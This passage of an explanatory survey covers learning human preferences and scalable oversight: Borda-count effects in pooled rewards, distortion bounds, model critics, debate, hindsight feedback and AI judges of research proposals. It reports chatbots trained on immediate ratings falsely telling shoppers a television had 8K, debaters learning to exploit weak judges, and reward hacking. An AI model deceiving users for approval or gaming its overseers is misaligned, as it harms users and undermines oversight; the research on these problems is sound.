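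Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they show that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. Every explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three absurd explanations above are barely longer than that description. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost no length, so a sensible explanation is about as simple as one with the opposite goal. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than the three absurd ones, because it has to specify when people are biased and by how much.

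Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions about goals and planners would let a program learn the rest from data. They think it is too strong to assume that people are rational apart from random noise, because many human biases are systematic. But they call it promising to start from that assumption and then let the program adjust the planner to fit what people do.

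It helps to assume that evaluators comparing two options usually pick the one they consider better and are usually right. This rules out a person who always picks the option they want less and a person who wants nothing. It still allows for perfect rationality, and it does not settle which choices are mistakes. People who prefer a flattering answer may enjoy the flattery or may mistake it for sound judgement, and their comparisons look the same either way. Developers will train the model to flatter if they treat the preference as a goal, but will overrule a choice that some users meant if they treat it as a mistake. They could point out the flattery and ask again, but only by assuming that the new choice is closer to what the person wants.

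### One reward for people who disagree

Most datasets pool comparisons from many people, who probably disagree partly because their values differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to such data ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common.

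The reason is that, at the best fit, the predicted wins for each option match its actual wins. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\hat r$ is the learned reward, then

$$\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))}}.$$

The left side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The right side increases with an option's learned reward, so the learned reward and the Borda count rank the options in the same order.

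Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. In this version, which uses made-up values, 80 percent of the students are well off, and each student always picks the option worth more to them.

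| Extra advice | Value to well-off students | Value to poorer students | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 50 | 10.8 | 20% |

The grant advice has by far the highest average value but gets the lowest learned reward, because a mild preference among the majority outweighs a very strong one among the minority. If the advice were worth only 4 points to poorer students, its average value would be 1.6, the lowest of the three, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such data.

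The order is still correct if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every option. Giving strong preferences little weight is not always a fault, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

Borda count also differs from majority rule. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, so it wins 60 percent of its comparisons. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 percent, so B gets the highest reward. Without C in the data, A would have come first. The 60 people who favour A could also put it first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40 percent.

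*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts all these failures in RLHF: majorities are dissatisfied, minorities' preferences disappear, and people label strategically. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn participant decides. A person's answers count only if that person is drawn, and they alone then determine the outcome, so there is no reason to misreport.

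Sometimes majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no consistent order to learn. If equal numbers of people rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single score can reproduce this cycle, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for general preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Real annotators share many preferences, so cycles may be rarer in practice.

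### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

A single evaluator can create the same problem by following different instructions at different times. In a public Anthropic dataset, people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of judgements and on both together. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

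| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row is for a reward model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range is wide where the labels conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. Without this adjustment, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1 percent of the time, more often than the standard model did.

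Caution works here because conflicting labels are a sign of danger. It would not help the poorer students, because the low end of the range for grant advice comes from the well-off students, who have no interest in it.

### How much average value can pooling lose?

In the college example, the best choice has an average value of 10.8 and the learned reward selects one worth 3, so the result is 3.6 times worse than it could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this ratio *distortion* when they take the worst case over all possible populations. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness $\beta$. If each person gives one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least

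$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 |

Comparisons contain less information about how strongly people prefer an option when people choose more reliably. When people are nearly certain of every choice, they pick the option they prefer almost every time, whether they care a little or a lot. A perfectly consistent evaluator could not settle the gamble for the same reason.

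RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the KL divergence from the starting model is limited. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average, and its distortion matches the minimum. This guarantee concerns only the worst case. Nash learning would also choose essay tips for the students, because the tips win at least 80 percent of their comparisons with either alternative.

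*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, assesses RLHF more favourably. It analyses RLHF with a cap on the rewards and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and those that the starting model gives. If the two have the same distribution, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the minimum. Otherwise, the loss grows in proportion to the logarithm of the largest ratio between their probabilities. Developers can reduce this mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own answers.

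All these methods give everyone the same mixture of answers, but a chatbot often knows something about its user. If it gave grant advice to the poorer students and essay tips to the rest, the average value would be 12.4, higher than any single choice could achieve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method for tailoring answers to groups in this way. It achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison from each person. For a group whose members share a favourite answer, the distortion approaches 1, which would mean no loss.

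Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person for training, and measured the results with ratings they had held back. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. However, developers have to list the groups in advance, and the chatbot needs information on which groups each user belongs to. The smaller a group is, the larger the dataset has to be, because fewer of the comparisons come from its members.

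## Can evaluators be helped to judge what they cannot check alone?

Comparisons can show what people want only if the evaluators can tell which of two answers is better. Language models now write programs, research plans and mathematical arguments that few people can check in the time they have. Saunders and colleagues found with summaries that more time doesn't always help. Lang and Forré mention the harder case of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which an evaluator may be unable to assess even when they can see every line. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors *scalable oversight*.

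White lines that showed depth helped people judge the robot hand, but such aids don't help someone who can see everything and still can't follow it. More comparisons from the same people would repeat the same mistakes, and the proposal to model evaluators' beliefs has not yet been tested on real evaluators. Other researchers have tried to help evaluators judge better, or to do without them.

### A critic that points to the flaw

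The simplest kind of help is a language model that lists the flaws in an answer for the evaluator. Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding one. An evaluator might need an hour to find a bug in a long program, but only a minute to run the program on an input that the model predicts will break it.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques written by models help people evaluate summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques helped people find flaws, but that the critics sometimes described problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. Critiques will therefore keep working only if critics improve at least as fast as answers become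 harder to criticise.

How much a critique helps depends on what the judge does with it. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong. A judge working alone approves 50 percent of the wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of the right ones. A critic finds a real flaw in 60 percent of the wrong answers and reports a nonexistent flaw in 20 percent of the right ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
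|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Takes the critic's word | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Checks each flaw the critic reports | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The last row assumes the judge always recognises an invented flaw, and the critic is as likely to find flaws the judge would miss as flaws the judge would catch. If the flaws the critic found included every flaw the judge would have caught alone, the total would be 25 mistakes instead of 15.

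Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with language models in every role. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called *consultancy*, the judge received arguments only from the model that wrote the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check.

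The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 when the critic joined in. Macro-F1 averages the judge's score for identifying correct solutions and its score for identifying incorrect ones. If 70 percent of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 70 percent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 41 percent.

| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with a critic |
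|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Reducing wrong approvals helps training more than reducing wrong rejections, because a policy rewarded for a wrong answer learns to give more like it, while leaving a good answer unrewarded only misses a chance to reinforce it.

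In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often after seeing a critic's response, and summarised its disagreement instead of evaluating it, like the judge in the example above who takes the critic's word. Elasky and colleagues propose testing for both problems before using the method, but call this rule a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. The effect also varied with the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

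Letting the two models answer each other made no measurable difference. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, at a lower cost.

### Two models argue before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018 to help a judge decide questions that are too hard to answer alone. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped each debater would expose the other's false claims, so the judge would only have to settle the points in dispute.

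Early experiments gave mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. So some of the benefit came from debaters quoting text that the judge lacked rather than from better checking. Evaluators of code or research plans, by contrast, usually have the whole text.

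Two 2025 studies with human participants had different results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that people judged disputed factual claims significantly more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. The benefit was largest, at 15.2 percent, for participants with mainstream beliefs. If the mainstream view was usually right, these participants needed less correction than the sceptics.

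*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less success. Participants answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help, and some read its arguments for both possible answers. They routinely deferred to the model and were no more accurate overall than the model alone, even with a financial incentive. Deferring was sensible for someone who wanted to answer correctly, since the model was right about 75 percent of the time, but an evaluator who defers provides no check on the model. Participants still showed some independent judgement, moving towards the model's answer less often when it was wrong.

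The largest recent experiment is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose ten science and technology topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. Each participant picked a statement before and after reading one debate. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

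| Test | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and if 92 people guessed at random, at least 57.6 percent of them would be right about one time in eleven. The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its rise could be a return towards the 50 percent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 does not support this.

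AI judges had less to gain because they often knew the answers already. A judge that starts out mostly right can be persuaded to abandon more correct answers than it has wrong ones to fix. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Among people, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result in the study. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, a lone judge who was right gave up the correct answer more often than a lone judge who was wrong adopted it, even though those who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, this pattern reversed.

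### Judging after the outcome

An evaluator who rates advice immediately must guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *RLHS* showing evaluators the outcome before they rate the advice. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so they use a language model to simulate them.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after talking to the chatbot, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the value to the user of what follows. Immediate feedback and hindsight feedback measure

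$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}[U(s,z)],$$

where $b$ is the user's belief about the world and $P^W$ is the simulator's. The chatbot's words still affect $z$, and so what the user does. But under hindsight feedback they no longer affect the estimate of how well it goes, provided the simulator doesn't read the conversation.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in an imaginary shop. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary gave a utility of 0.5.

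Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If a chatbot says so, the customer is disappointed and the utility is 0. If it falsely claims that a television has 8K, the customer leaves happy but the utility is −1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings made such false claims, and its ratings rose during training while true utility fell. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that no television had 8K.

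A larger language model supplied all the ratings used in training. To evaluate the results, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned half to each kind of chatbot.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
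| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. A developer comparing them on immediate satisfaction, as OpenAI partly did in its trial of the GPT-4o update, would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. Hindsight training in the shop also brought a small improvement on a hallucination benchmark, where higher is better. The hindsight model scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

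Hindsight reveals only some mistakes. In the study with people, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but customers who bought nothing got no further information, so they would not notice if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator need not reward the chatbot for lying, because the simulator's errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. That seems right, but the chatbot could still exploit the errors. If the simulator wrongly expected every cheap television to break, training would favour expensive ones. A shop is also easy to simulate, because a table lists each product's features. No such table exists for career or medical advice, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation.

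### Another model as the judge

Developers can also let a language model make the comparisons, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they had written themselves. Model judges can also do better than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, language models playing people with particular beliefs judged debates correctly 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the corresponding people.

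Those claims had known answers, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI judges on a task that has none. The judges choose between two AI safety research proposals, and a choice counts as right if it matches an experienced researcher's. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart.

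Scores from researchers outside the discussion matched these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Because there were so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the leading models on general tests of agent work.

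Some of Fable 5's mistakes were systematic, so a developer could not compensate for them by collecting many more labels, as they could with random mistakes. Baig and colleagues had asked the judges not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60 percent implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

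A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, and scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting. A more basic problem is that the benchmark measures agreement with researchers rather than the success of the research, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

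*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found a similar weakness on a much larger scale. Nearly 7,000 scientists rated ideas that language models had developed from the scientists' own papers, and AI judges agreed only weakly with their ratings. A fairly small reward model trained on the ratings did up to 27 percent better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. However, the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued probability over novelty, and a reward model that predicts their ratings well will reproduce those preferences.

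Models do much better when they can use experiments to check whether they are right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or expert designed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with less than half the computing time, an advantage Sherburn estimates at 2.3 times (range 1.15 to 4.37). *TASTE*, by contrast, requires a verdict before any experiments are run, and nobody ever scores the outcome.

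### Results that a program can check

When a program can check the result, training doesn't need a judge. The program can run code against tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or verify each step of a formal proof. Being long, confident or flattering doesn't improve an answer's score on these checks.

The check still has to capture what people want, which the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did not. A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will confirm this. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the original items. Reading a short specification is still much easier for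 an evaluator than checking a long program.

Many tasks have no such check. Elasky and colleagues mention creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where training still relies on experts' labels or ratings by other models. In AI safety, Baig and colleagues point to forecasts of risks from future systems, which nobody can yet compare with the facts, and to detecting deception, which requires knowing what a model believes and intends. Personal advice also lacks a check unless its results arrive soon enough to measure.

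### Does help remove the limit or move it?

Supporters of debate think it can remove the limit, because a judge can be less capable than the debaters. A false argument must go wrong somewhere, and a capable opponent can show the judge where. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed formal versions of debate in which the computation an honest debater needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem, while a dishonest debater gains nothing from using exponentially more. There is also some evidence from training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first to show that training with debate produces less reward hacking than training with ordinary AI feedback.

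The opposing view is that a judge who gets help is still limited by the helper, or by their own ability to use the help. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, though a diverse jury may reduce this danger. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but taught debaters to exploit the judge. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of oversight. All four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate held up best.

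The second view is more worrying when a policy is trained on the judge's verdicts. Elasky's critics and Carro's debaters worked on answers that had not been optimised against them. A policy trained on the verdicts of a judge who is helped by a critic gets the most reward from convincing answers whose flaws the critic misses, even if such answers are rare at first. The critic would have to keep improving as the policy did, much as a reward model needs new comparisons when its policy changes.

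For code and logic puzzles, the supporters have the better case, because anyone can check a counterexample by running it. For research proposals, an objection is itself a judgement, and the evaluator may be no better at assessing it than at assessing the proposal. The discussions in *TASTE* illustrate this. After researchers heard each other's objections, their agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell from 53 to 49 percent across all judgements. Among strongly confident judgements it rose from 59 to 68 percent, with the second figure based on 65 comparisons.
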